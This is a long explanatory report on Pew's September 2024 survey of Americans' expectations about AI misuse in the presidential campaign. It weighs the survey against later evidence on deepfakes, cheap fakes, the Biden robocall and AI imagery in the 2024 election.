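# Pew's September 2024 survey on AI in the presidential campaign, and what AI then did

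## What Pew asked in 2024 and what Americans answered

In September 2024, seven weeks before the US presidential election, the polling organisation Pew Research Center published a survey on how Americans expected AI to be used in the campaign. The election was the first presidential contest since chatbots and image generators had come into wide use. About 39% of adults expected AI to be used mostly for bad purposes, and 5% expected it to be used mostly for good ones. Republicans and Democrats gave nearly the same answers.

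The worry was chiefly about generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity agency, explained to election officials that such software uses statistical models to learn patterns in existing data and make new content from them. A deepfake is media made or altered with AI that shows a person saying or doing something they did not, such as a cloned voice or a video of a speech the person never gave. In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, Paris and Donovan coined the term "cheap fake" for misleading manipulations made without AI, using only ordinary editing software or none at all, such as slowing a clip down, filming a lookalike or relabelling footage of one event as another.

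### How the survey worked

Pew Research Center surveyed 9,720 adults from 26 August to 2 September 2024 and published the results on 19 September in *Americans in both parties are concerned over the impact of AI* (2024). All the respondents belonged to the American Trends Panel, a group of people who have agreed to take Pew's surveys regularly.

Pew recruits its survey panel by post. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2024), it draws a random sample of households from the US Postal Service's address file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and invites the adult in each household with the next birthday. Before 2018, it recruited panelists through random telephone dialling. Most members answer online. For this survey, 9,720 of the 10,645 panelists sampled (91%) responded, 280 of them by telephone. The response rate falls to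 3% after accounting for the many households that never reply to the first letter and the some members who later drop out.

Pew corrects for the losses by weighting, which means counting some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the adult population on gender, race, ethnicity, party affiliation, education and other traits. This works as long as people who join the panel have roughly the same views on AI as people with the same traits who don't, which no weighting scheme can guarantee.

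Pew asked 4,878 respondents two questions about AI in the campaign and the other 4,842 two questions about technology companies. The margin of sampling error for the full sample is plus or minus 1.3 percentage points. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the margin for each half is about 1.8 points.

The split also means nobody answered both pairs of questions, so the answers cannot be cross-tabulated to show whether the people who expected AI to do harm were the same people who doubted the companies.

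### The two questions on AI

Pew Research Center (2024) began with a short definition of AI that mentioned text chats and the creation of videos and images. It then asked respondents to think about "how AI might be used during the presidential campaign" and to choose among "mostly used for good purposes", "mostly used for bad purposes" and "used about equally for good and bad purposes". They could also answer "not sure". Pew rotated the good and bad options to keep their order from biasing the results.

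In the survey, 39% of Americans expected AI to be used mostly for bad purposes in the presidential campaign, 5% expected mostly good uses, 27% expected an even balance, and 28% were not sure. Mostly bad uses was the most common answer, but it was a majority view only among the 71% who expressed an opinion, about 55% of whom chose it. The 39% figure is safer to quote because the unsure were not a random slice of the public. Among people aged 65 and older, 39% were unsure, compared with 17% of adults under 30.

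In its other AI question, Pew asked how concerned people were that anyone trying to sway the election would use AI to make and spread "fake or misleading information" about the candidates and their campaigns. Pew's headline figure of 57% combines the 30% who were extremely concerned and the 27% who were very concerned. Another 25% were somewhat concerned, 5% not too concerned and 1% not at all. Only 10% were unsure, so many people who had no view on the overall balance of uses evidently had one about fakes. Concern is looser than a forecast, because a person can be extremely concerned about an event that they think has a one in ten chance of happening.

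Republicans and Democrats gave almost the same answers. In the survey, 41% of Republicans and 39% of Democrats expected AI to be used mostly for bad purposes, and 56% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about fakes. The half-sample included somewhat more than 2,000 people from each party, and a two-point gap between groups of that size is well within sampling error.

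Age mattered more. All age groups were about equally likely to expect mostly bad uses of AI, but 35% of adults under 30 expected an even mix of good and bad, against 20% of those 65 and older. The oldest group was the least sure how people would use AI, yet the most concerned about fakes, at 68% compared with 48% of adults under 30.

Pew did not define "good" and "bad", which makes the 39% hard to check against events. Many Americans disapprove of ordinary campaign uses of AI, so a respondent could expect "mostly bad" uses without expecting any deepfakes. In October 2023 AP-NORC (2023), the polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked whether various uses of AI in the coming election would be a good or a bad thing. 83% called it bad for candidates to make false or misleading images for their advertisements, but 66% also said this of touching up photos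 or videos, 62% of tailoring advertisements to individual voters, and 56% of letting chatbots answer voters' questions about a campaign. When Pew Research Center (2025) later asked people to imagine liking a local candidate's speech and then learning that AI had written it, 71% said they would think less favourably of the candidate.

### The two questions on technology companies

The other half-sample answered questions that did not mention AI. Pew gave Facebook, X, TikTok and Google as examples and asked whether technology companies have "a responsibility to prevent the misuse of their platforms" to influence the November election; 77% said yes and 21% said no. Pew then asked how confident people were that the companies would prevent such misuse. Only 3% were very confident, 17% were somewhat confident, 47% were not too confident and 32% were not at all confident.

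Pew had put similar questions to the public before, which allows a comparison over six years.

| Survey | Companies have a responsibility | Very or somewhat confident | Not too or not at all confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2018 | 76% | 33% | 66% |
| January 2020 | 78% | 25% | 74% |
| July–August 2020 | 75% | 27% | 73% |
| August–September 2024 | 77% | 20% | 79% |

Americans' belief that the companies had this duty hardly changed between 2018 and 2024, but the share confident that they would carry it out fell from 33% to 20%. Pew changed the question's wording slightly. The 2018 version concerned midterm elections, and Pew added TikTok to the list of examples in 2024. Neither change looks big enough to account for the 13-point fall. Much of the fall had happened by January 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT appeared, so generative AI did not cause that part.

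Among Democrats, 84% said the companies had this duty, compared with 72% of Republicans, up from 64% in August 2020 (both groups include independents who lean toward the party). Between 2018 and 2024, the share who lacked confidence in the companies rose from 72% to 80% among Republicans and from 62% to 79% among Democrats, nearly closing the gap between the parties. However, the share of Republicans who were "not at all confident" fell from 43% in 2020 to 33% in 2024.

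### Whether people trusted themselves to spot fakes

The 20% figure does not measure how well people thought they could recognise a fake. Other polls asked about that, but Pew did not in these four questions.

Elon University in North Carolina surveyed 1,020 adults in April 2024, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. Rainie and Husser (2024), in *AI & Politics ‘24*, reported that 45% were not confident they could detect a faked or altered photo, 47% a video and 52% an audio recording. About 70% were not confident that most voters could detect any of the three. Adults under 35 were more confident in their own abilities than older adults were, and men were more confident than women. The survey relied on respondents' own judgments and did not test whether the confident ones were better at detecting fakes.

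In June 2025, after the election, Pew asked 5,023 Americans how confident they were that they could tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 53% were not too or not at all confident, 35% were somewhat confident, and 12% were very or extremely confident. It also reports that 76% considered being able to tell extremely or very important. The question covered such material in general, so the answers are only indirect evidence of how people felt about campaign fakes.

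### Other polls on AI and the election

Elon also asked whether AI would help or hurt "the election process". In its survey, 39% said hurt and 5% said help, by coincidence the same shares as in Pew's, while 17% expected little effect and 37% were unsure. But the parties differed on this wording, with 49% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats expecting harm. Elon's sample was about a fifth the size of Pew's half-sample, so its party figures are less precise, but the gap is a reason not to assume that Republicans and Democrats agree about AI however the question is asked. Agreement may depend on whether the question is about AI or about elections, which Republicans already distrusted more than Democrats did.

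Unlike Pew's survey, the Elon University Poll's *AI and elections, politics and democracy* (2024) also asked how likely three abuses of AI were to affect the outcome of the presidential election: manipulating social media, generating fake information, and targeting voters to persuade them to stay at home. Some 78% of respondents thought at least one of these was very or somewhat likely to affect the outcome.

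In an AP-NORC poll of October 2023, 58% of Americans thought AI would increase the spread of false or misleading information in the election, 34% expected not much difference and 6% expected a decrease. In the summer of 2024, AP-NORC asked instead whether AI would make factual information about the election harder or easier to find. *State of the Facts 2024* (2024) reported that 43% said harder and 16% said easier. ABC News' *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information* reported that about four in ten expected no change. The drop from 58% to 43% doesn't show that worry was fading, because a person can believe that falsehoods will multiply and still expect to find the facts. By the summer, respondents also had real cases to consider, including the January 2024 robocall that imitated President Biden's voice.

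The worry continued after the 2024 election. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) cites a March 2026 Marist poll in which 85% of respondents thought AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about that year's midterms.

### Where the worry came from

Few Americans can have seen many political deepfakes by 2023, which raises the question of what their concern was based on. *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* (Yan, Morrow and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at Northeastern and Stanford, investigates this using a survey of 1,000 US adults from August 2023, a year before Pew's and some months before the Biden robocall. The survey firm Dynata filled quotas to resemble the population instead of sampling at random, and the sample had too few people over 65 (11%, against 19% in the census) and too few college graduates.

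In the survey Yan and colleagues analyzed, 44.6% of respondents were very concerned that AI could spread misinformation during the 2024 election, and 38.8% were somewhat concerned. The total of 83.4% is close to the 82% in Pew's survey who were at least somewhat concerned about fakes. Yan and colleagues then used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of being concerned vary with each characteristic while holding the others constant.

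People who followed AI news more often were more likely to be concerned. Each step up a seven-step scale, from "never" to "several times an hour", multiplied the odds of concern by 1.28. Television was the only source of AI news with a statistically significant link to concern, multiplying the odds by 1.47. If 80% of people who do not get AI news from television were concerned (odds of four to one), the figure for people who do would be about 85% (odds of 5.9 to one). That difference is modest, and the 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from 1.03, almost no effect, to 2.11.

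Using AI tools made no detectable difference to people's concern. About a third of the sample had tried ChatGPT, the image generator DALL-E or something similar, and their odds of concern were 1.04 times those of everyone else, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.28. The researchers had expected experience with the tools to reassure people. AP-NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2023) also counts against that idea, since 66% of those more familiar with AI tools expected more misinformation, compared with 51% of those less familiar.

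These results do not show that television made people worry. The survey took place once, so it cannot establish whether the viewing or the worry came first, and anxious people may watch more news about what makes them anxious. A third factor could also produce both, such as a strong interest in politics or age, since the viewers were older than the non-viewers. The researchers adjusted for age, but when they looked at each age group separately, the link was significant only among people 65 and older, who numbered about 108 in the sample. In that group, 91% of viewers and 74% of non-viewers were concerned. One significant result among six age groups is not very strong evidence. The viewing figures were also self-reported, and nobody measured what the programmes had said about AI. *Survey questions appendix* (Yan, Morrow and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the survey form, which offered "TV and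 radio" as a single answer. The study does make it hard to argue that the concern came mainly from people's own use of the tools.

### What the answers can be checked against

Pew's results can be compared with the record on three points, each of which needs different evidence. The 39% is about the balance of uses. Checking it would mean weighing all the ways campaigns, voters and outsiders used AI, including routine ones such as drafting fundraising emails, which leave far less trace than a cloned voice. The 57% is about whether people would make and spread AI fakes about the candidates. A few well-documented cases are enough to show that they did, but not how much concern was warranted. The 20% is about the companies' performance against all kinds of misuse, including cheap fakes and influence operations run by people.

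Elon University's survey asked whether AI would change who won, but Pew's did not. Evidence that AI moved few votes could refute Elon's 78% figure. It would not refute Pew's figures, because a campaign can be full of bad uses of AI that persuade nobody.

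## The case that AI misuse mattered little in the 2024 campaign

Six weeks after the election, the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact reviewed falsehoods from the campaign. *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024) found many, about vote counting, postal ballots and voting machines, but most had spread as text posts on social media, images and videos taken out of context, or cheap fakes. Paul Barrett of New York University told PolitiFact that generative AI "turned out not to be necessary to mislead voters".

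Some of the most successful claims needed no fabricated media. Donald Trump said repeatedly that people were bringing illegal immigrants into the country to vote, and by October more than half of Americans told pollsters they were concerned about noncitizens voting. Trump and his running mate, JD Vance, also said that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets. AI images of animal abuse then flooded the internet, but the candidates had already made the story famous. Tuquero relied on PolitiFact's fact-checks and interviews with researchers, so the review is an informed judgment rather than a measurement.

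### Seventy-eight cases

Two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examined every case in the WIRED AI Elections Project, the magazine's list of known uses of AI to make political content during the 2024 elections worldwide. They published their analysis as *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

They sorted the cases by apparent intent. A fake recording of a candidate saying something they never said counted as deceptive. Parody, open campaign uses such as translating a speech, and chatbots' wrong answers to genuine questions did not. By this test, 39 of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. Campaigning was the most common non-deceptive use, and in 19 of the 22 campaign cases the aim seemed to be better campaign material. One California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to read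 out typed messages when meeting voters. Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces. Without them, the non-deceptive share is 39 of 74, or 53%.

AI use that isn't deceptive can still do harm. A voter who gets the wrong polling date from a chatbot is misinformed regardless of anyone's intent, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves count chatbot errors as a problem.

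For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor to make something similar without AI would cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One of the videos, which WIRED had listed as AI-made, actually featured a hired actor. Some of the cheap fakes they describe took even less work. An editor made the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appear to predict his opponent's victory by cutting "not" out of a speech.

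The list is the weak point. It has 78 entries for a year in which as many as two billion people were expected to vote, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that either election deepfakes were rare or many are missing. They note that a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, has 133 entries, though it starts in September 2023. Journalists are more likely to record a striking use of AI than a dull one, and they cannot record a fake that nobody recognised. The 50% is therefore a share of the cases that reporters noticed around the world, and a poor estimate of how Americans used AI in their own campaign. The cost estimates are less affected, because they show what each known fake would have required.

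### Why cheaper fakes might change little

A false claim affects an election only if somebody makes it, it reaches voters, and some of those voters believe it and act on it. Generative AI cuts the cost of making the claim to almost nothing. It helps much less with distribution, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider the bottleneck. A propagandist with a thousand fake videos still needs followers or advertising money to get anyone to watch them.

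Whether people believe a claim depends largely on what they already think. They look for information that fits their views and examine it less carefully when they find it. People are therefore most likely to believe a false claim when they already agree with its message, and they will accept even a crude one, such as an old photograph with a new caption or footage from a video game. People who disagree with the message will probably reject the claim however realistic it looks. Extra fakes compete for the attention of the same partisans, who already had plenty of misinformation before AI.

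Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, develop the argument at greater length and add evidence that voters are hard to persuade by any means. They cite Kalla and Broockman's analysis of 40 field experiments, in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. They also cite a later experiment in which Aggarwal and colleagues showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. If professional campaigns have this much trouble influencing voters, someone using a voice-cloning tool should not expect to do better.

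The obvious objection is that AI makes fakes cheap to produce in bulk. A few hundred dollars is little for one video, but a thousand different videos at $300 each would cost $300,000, and software could produce them for a tiny fraction of that. Kapoor and Narayanan can answer that the videos would still need viewers. That is a good answer for an account with no audience, but a weaker one for a politician or influencer who already has millions of followers and might well use more fakes if they cost nothing. Simon and Altay concede that cheap, realistic AI content may displace some crude fakes, and they regard its effect on persuasion as an open question.

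The argument's proponents also acknowledge its limits. Kapoor and Narayanan think it applies best to close, polarised races in which the main parties can reach voters equally well, which fairly describes the 2024 presidential contest. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more influence where little other information circulates, which might include many local races. The point about demand is also stronger for claims about candidates than for claims about voting procedures. A Democrat has partisan reasons to dismiss a fake picture of Kamala Harris in communist dress, but no such reason to dismiss a wrong closing time for the polls.

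### How much of the misinformation involved AI

The most useful American count comes from the News Literacy Project, a nonprofit that teaches people to judge the reliability of news. It began collecting viral falsehoods about the election in July 2023. *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard* gives the final total as 941 examples, of which 6%, or about 56, involved AI. The most common tactic, with 147 examples, was "sheer assertion", in which people stated something false without evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan report, using the same project's data, that cheap fakes appeared seven times as often as AI content. When bare assertions and invented quotations are included, falsehoods made without AI outnumbered those involving AI by about sixteen to one.

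An earlier count in the News Literacy Project's *Track the trends* found AI in 45 of 672 examples, or 7%. Allowing for rounding, between 7 and 16 of the 269 examples added after that involved AI. So AI's share of the collection did not rise as the election approached, which is evidence against the late wave of deepfakes that people feared.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, published an even lower figure. Clegg (2024), the company's president of global affairs, wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that ratings on AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation. The figure covers the periods of the U.S. election and ten other major elections, including India's and the European Parliament's. Meta's international fact-checking partners made the ratings, according to Axios' *Elections dodge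 deepfake threat* (2024).

The numerator of Clegg's figure contains only AI content on political and social subjects, while the denominator appears to contain misinformation on every subject, including health and celebrity rumours. People often read the figure as AI's share of political misinformation, but that share could have been higher. Clegg gave no separate figure for the United States. He also gave no totals, so the number of AI items could have been large even at a low percentage, since 1% of a million ratings would be 10,000. Meta also had an interest in reporting that its platforms had coped well.

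Simon and Altay quote a finding by the fact-checking organisation Logically Facts that AI misinformation made up 1.35% of 1,695 fact-checks, or about 23 items.

All these counts depend on what fact-checkers chose to examine. They tend to pick claims that are already spreading, and AI fakes were newsworthy in 2024, which could have pushed AI's share up. Fact-checkers would have missed fakes that circulated privately or fooled everyone, which would have pushed it down. The counts also give each item equal weight, regardless of how many people saw it. Still, organisations with different methods all found AI in a small minority of the misinformation they examined, and only a large and consistent bias could hide a major role for AI in misinformation.

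### The Biden robocall

The best-known American case began with Steve Kramer, a veteran political consultant. According to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the telephone networks, Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician from New Orleans, at 8:57 on the morning of Saturday, 20 January 2024. The magician used ElevenLabs' voice-cloning software and sent back two recordings at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. According to the Washington Examiner's *New Orleans magician claims rival Democratic campaign asked him to make fake*, the magician said that making the audio took less than 20 minutes and cost $1.

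In the recording, a voice like President Biden's told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election" and used one of Biden's favourite words, "malarkey". Kramer gave a robocall firm a list of likely Democratic voters and told it to display the phone number of a former state party chair who was helping to run the write-in campaign for Biden. The firm placed 9,581 calls on Sunday evening, two days before the New Hampshire primary.

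The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It calculated the fine at $1,000 for each of 3,000 verified calls, then doubled the total because of the gravity of the conduct. The offence was falsifying the caller ID, which would have been illegal whatever recording was played. The cloned voice was part of the evidence that Kramer meant to deceive. Lingo Telecom, which carried calls for the operation, settled for $1 million.

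In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 criminal charges, 11 of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Kramer admitted arranging the calls and testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI. The defence argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in it. In a separate civil suit that Kramer ignored, a federal court ordered him in November 2025 to pay $22,500 to three voters. He told reporters that he would pay neither that sum nor the FCC's fine (Insurance Journal, 2025).

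Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a voice impersonator could have made the same recording about as easily, and the details mostly support this. Kramer got the message to voters with a voter list, a robocall firm and a false number, all old techniques. AI saved him some money and the trouble of finding a good impersonator on a weekend.

It is less clear whether the calls stopped anyone from voting. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that many people would believe the president was personally phoning to ask them not to vote. According to the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), all three voters in the civil suit realised the call was not from Biden, and all three voted. But three people who went on to sue are not a typical sample. The FCC also describes a woman who, when the former party chair returned her call, said that President Biden had called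 her. Politicians often record messages for automated calls, so she could have believed the message was his without thinking he had dialled her number himself. Biden won the primary anyway, as a write-in candidate.

The argument about demand applies less well to the robocall, because Kramer sent it to people who had not sought it, in the voice of a politician many of them trusted. The case that the robocall mattered little therefore depends on its small scale and the cheap alternatives to AI, not on the idea that people only believe what they want to hear.

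### The Taylor Swift images

In August 2024 Trump posted a set of images on his social network, Truth Social, suggesting that the singer Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the images. Some were AI-generated pictures of women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts, in a post labeled "satire". Another was a fabricated picture of Swift urging people to vote for Trump, which may have been made with AI or ordinary editing software. Two were genuine photographs of a Trump supporter who was a Swift fan.

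AI supplied a crowd of Taylor Swift fans that Trump's supporters would otherwise have had to find, dress and photograph. But the false endorsement did not require AI, since anyone could have added text to an existing picture of Swift. The News Literacy Project's *Track the trends* describes the first entry in its collection, a photograph of Lady Gaga speaking at a 2020 Biden event that somebody had doctored so that she appeared to endorse Trump. Exaggerated popularity, including invented endorsements and inflated crowds, accounted for nearly 20% of the false claims in the final count.

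The images may even have backfired. In its review *AI and the 2024 Election Part III*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, recounts that social media users questioned the images at once and journalists corrected the record. Swift later endorsed Harris and said the fakes had contributed to her decision to announce her vote. The institute takes this as evidence that true speech is the best remedy for false speech, though few victims of deepfakes have Swift's audience, as it acknowledges.

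The same review concludes that deepfakes played a minor role in the election and that nothing suggests they had a widespread effect on the results. It distinguishes between lies about candidates, which opponents have a strong incentive to rebut, and lies about the voting process, which officials may have to rebut. Its example of the latter is a video that appeared to show an election worker destroying ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, which county officials and police quickly exposed as fraudulent. R Street Institute calls the video a deepfake, but Tuquero groups videos of this kind with a Russian operation that used actors and staged scenes. If this video was also staged, even a review that found little harm from AI mistook ordinary footage for a deepfake.

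### What may have gone unseen

Some researchers think it is too early to be confident. David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, points out in Tech Brew's *What happened to the ‘AI election’?* that the public did not understand what had happened in the 2016 election until around 2018, after a federal investigation began to uncover it. He suspects AI misinformation may be concentrated in targeted ads and encrypted messages, where outsiders rarely see it. He also suspects a full account may never emerge unless governments force the platforms to cooperate.

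Simon and Altay cite two studies. Brennen and colleagues manually searched Meta's and Google's public archives of political advertisements and found no widespread use of AI to deceive voters in the US general election. Garimella and Chauchard studied viral messages on the encrypted service WhatsApp in India and found that fewer than two dozen of 1,858 contained AI-generated content. Neither study is conclusive, because the people searching the archives had to recognise AI when they saw it, and a study of viral messages would miss a fake tailored to a single recipient.

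Simon and Altay agree that researchers need much better data, but they argue that if AI had swayed voters in large numbers, even poor data would have shown some sign of it. They think the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones. That is a reasonable inference about a national swing of several points, but it is less reassuring about a presidential election, which a much smaller shift in a few closely divided states can decide.

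## The case that AI was misused in ways that mattered

Most people who think AI did harm in 2024 don't claim that it changed who won. The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* describes a gradual harm in which voters find it harder to tell fact from fiction, the parties grow more hostile, and people lose trust in elections and in genuine evidence. It concedes that nobody has identified a direct, measurable effect on an election's outcome. Partnership on AI's *What Role Did AI Play in the 2024 U.S. Election?* (2024) lists "confusion, distrust, and desensitization" among the results, but says the overall impact may have been minimal.

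On this view, counting the voters fooled by fakes leaves out most of the damage, because fakes can also change how people feel about a candidate. Someone who sees a hundred pictures of Kamala Harris as a communist may come to despise her more, even if none of the pictures deceives them.

Harm of this kind is hard to measure, so the claim is hard to refute. In *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*, Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2023) explain that people see many messages and counter-messages over a long period, so researchers can rarely trace a change in attitude to a single deepfake. They call the lack of causal evidence linking political deepfakes to real-world outcomes a key gap in the research. No study has since shown that AI fakes changed votes in 2024.

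### How much AI material circulated

The largest count comes from X, formerly Twitter. For *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected 24.7 million posts containing election keywords from July to September 2024, with about 2.5 million images. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether each image was AI-generated, yes or no. The model gave a usable answer for about 90% of the images and classified 12.33% of those as AI-generated.

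To detect AI-written text, the researchers trained a smaller language model on 24,000 tweets, half written by people around the 2020 election and half by AI models imitating them. It classified only 1.37% of the posts as AI-written.

About 23% of the users who shared images shared at least one that GPT-4o had flagged, but a tenth of all image sharers posted 80% of the AI images. Chen and colleagues identified 128 "superspreaders", the accounts that most often posted widely reposted AI images. Of the 88 with a clear political leaning, 64 leaned right and 24 left. About 83% of the superspreaders paid for X Premium, which gives subscribers priority in replies and searches. These accounts already had the audience that sceptics think most propagandists lack.

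The 12.33% figure depends on how often GPT-4o was wrong. Chen and colleagues tested it on 1,200 AI-made images and 1,200 others, and it scored 0.96 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that really are AI-made) and recall (the share of AI-made images that are flagged). Half of the test images were AI-made, but most images on X were not, so even a low false-alarm rate would produce many false alarms there.

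Suppose, purely for illustration, that the detector caught 90% of AI images and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. If *p* is the true share of AI images, then:

0.1233 = 0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.0733 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.086

The true share would be about 8.6%. For every 10,000 images, the results would look like this:

| Illustrative example | Flagged as AI | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
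| AI-made | 776 | 86 | 862 |
| Not AI-made | 457 | 8,681 | 9,138 |
| Total | 1,233 | 8,767 | 10,000 |

More than a third of the flagged images would be false alarms. These assumed error rates are somewhat worse than the test score implies, but election posts include many edited graphics and memes, which may be harder to classify than the test images. If the detector wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary images, the true share would be about 3%.

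The text figure is even less reliable. A detector that wrongly flagged 1.37% of human posts would produce the same figure even if AI had written none of them. It could also have missed a lot of AI text, especially text that people had edited or that came from models it had not seen in training. The safest conclusion is that AI images were common on X and that the amount of AI text is unknown.

*The Meme Is the Message*, by Chang, Chen and colleagues, examined 239,526 election images on Instagram from April to August 2024 and found that 5.2% were AI-made. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the platforms, months and detectors differed, but both suggest that AI images were an ordinary part of the campaign online.

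That does not show that the images were deceptive, and neither team measured whether they misled anyone. The Instagram examples include Trump on a *Back to the Future* poster and Harris in Captain America's uniform. The Harris image also has a soldier with an arm growing out of his head. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) reports that advertisers have spent nearly $80 million on broadcasting AI advertisements in the 2026 election cycle, but that figure does not show that the advertisements were deceptive either.

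This also explains how AI could account for around a tenth of election images on X but only 6% of the falsehoods in the News Literacy Project's collection and less than 1% of Meta's fact-checked misinformation. Fact-checkers have little reason to rate a picture that makes no factual claim.

### What the deepfakes were for

Walker and colleagues at Purdue University have tried to sort political deepfakes by purpose. Since June 2023 they have collected cases for the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, starting from news reports and English-language social media posts and following the links to find more. For each case, they record who made it, whom it depicts, whether the person sharing it presented it as real, and what it seems intended to achieve. The database includes cheap fakes but originally excluded audio, such as the Biden robocall.

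The Purdue team told Tuquero that satire was the most common purpose, followed by harm to someone's reputation and then entertainment. The ranking fits the Knight First Amendment Institute's finding that half of 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. But the coders can label the same image as both satire and reputational harm. For example, a picture of Harris as a clown is satire, but its maker probably also hopes that people will think less of her.

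In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at 70 of the database's cases from the presidential election to see whether each was realistic and whether it flattered or attacked its subject.

| | Flattering | Attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Unrealistic | 43.5% | 34.8% |

Realistic attacks, which are what most people picture when they hear "deepfake", made up only 11.6% of cases, or about eight. New AI tools were no more likely than traditional editing to produce them. More than half of the deepfakes flattered their subjects, which counts against the claim that AI mainly spread hostility.

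Wack and colleagues argue that unrealistic fakes may still influence people through humour, emotion and association. Several showed Trump with P'Nut, a squirrel famous on Instagram. Animal control officers had put P'Nut down, which Trump's supporters treated as government overreach. These images could make viewers feel warmer towards Trump even if they knew the images were fake. This is plausible, since much ordinary political advertising works the same way, but the researchers classified the images without testing their effect on viewers.

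Daniel Schiff, one of the database's creators, told Tuquero that deepfakes had "seemingly quite effectively" stirred up partisan animosity. Chang and colleagues found partisan differences in how people used AI on Instagram. The AI share was 15.5% in messages attacking Democrats and 11% in those supporting Republicans, compared with 14% in messages attacking Republicans and 16% in those supporting Democrats. So Republican-leaning users used AI more in attacks than in praise, while Democratic-leaning users used it slightly more in praise.

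Other findings count against the idea that AI made the campaign much nastier. Chang and colleagues found that, after adjusting for follower count, AI images drew less engagement than other election posts, although combining AI with a meme gave a slight boost. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* summarises another finding from the X study, that AI images from superspreaders tended to draw more positive and less toxic responses. This does not settle the matter, because people who already agree with a post can reply warmly while growing more hostile towards the other side. Still, nobody has shown that seeing more AI images made partisans more hostile.

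All these databases are also tiny compared with the amount of material online. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) combined the Purdue database with fact-checks and news alerts and counted 231 deepfakes from May to December 2024. GPT-4o flagged roughly 275,000 images on X in three months. Most of those were probably not deepfakes, and many may have been repeats or false alarms, but the gap is large enough that journalists and researchers could have missed many cases.

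Of the 231 deepfakes, 149 appeared on six days in mid-August. Postiglione and colleagues connect the surge to the Democratic convention, which was about to begin. It might also reflect how the examples were collected, for instance if a few articles that week each gathered dozens of them.

### Pictures for existing falsehoods

AI images helped spread the false story that Haitian immigrants in Springfield were eating pets, though the story did not start with AI. Trump's supporters made AI pictures of cats and other animals, some of them holding pro-Trump signs, and Trump himself posted AI images on Truth Social. The pictures were not evidence for the claim, and those of cats holding signs were obviously fake. But they gave people a funny, easily shared way to repeat an accusation against a real group of immigrants. A viewer could laugh at a picture and still come away thinking there was some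 truth to the story.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, told Tuquero, however, that AI did not drive the spread of the pet-eating claims or of the falsehoods about federal relief after Hurricanes Helene and Milton. AI images may have kept the pet story going longer, but no one has measured by how much.

After the hurricane, an AI-generated image of a crying child holding a puppy in a boat spread on X. Some posts received millions of views, and many Republicans used the image to criticise the Biden administration's response. According to OPB's *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* (2024), other users quickly pointed out malformed limbs and blurring typical of AI. The Partnership on AI notes that some people kept sharing the image after learning it was fake, as a symbol of what survivors were going through.

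Fact-checking is not much use against that, because these people no longer cared whether the child in the picture existed. On the other hand, the suffering was real, and photographs of it were available. The picture misled people about the government's response only if they took it as evidence that officials had abandoned a particular child.

### The liar's dividend

AI can also help a politician who never uses it. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, anyone faced with genuine, damaging evidence can claim that AI made it. This advantage is called the "liar's dividend". A few deepfakes are enough to create it if the public worries about them, as most Americans in Pew's survey did.

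In August 2024 Trump claimed that pictures of a crowd of Harris supporters at a rally near Detroit were AI-generated. PolitiFact found that other evidence corroborated the pictures. Trump had made a similar claim in December 2023, after the Lincoln Project, a group of anti-Trump conservatives, released a montage of his gaffes. He said that AI had produced it, but the clips were real.

Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, faced a more damaging allegation. In September CNN reported that he had made offensive comments on a pornography forum, which he denied, blaming AI. An expert told a local television station that what Robinson described would be "nearly impossible", according to Tuquero.

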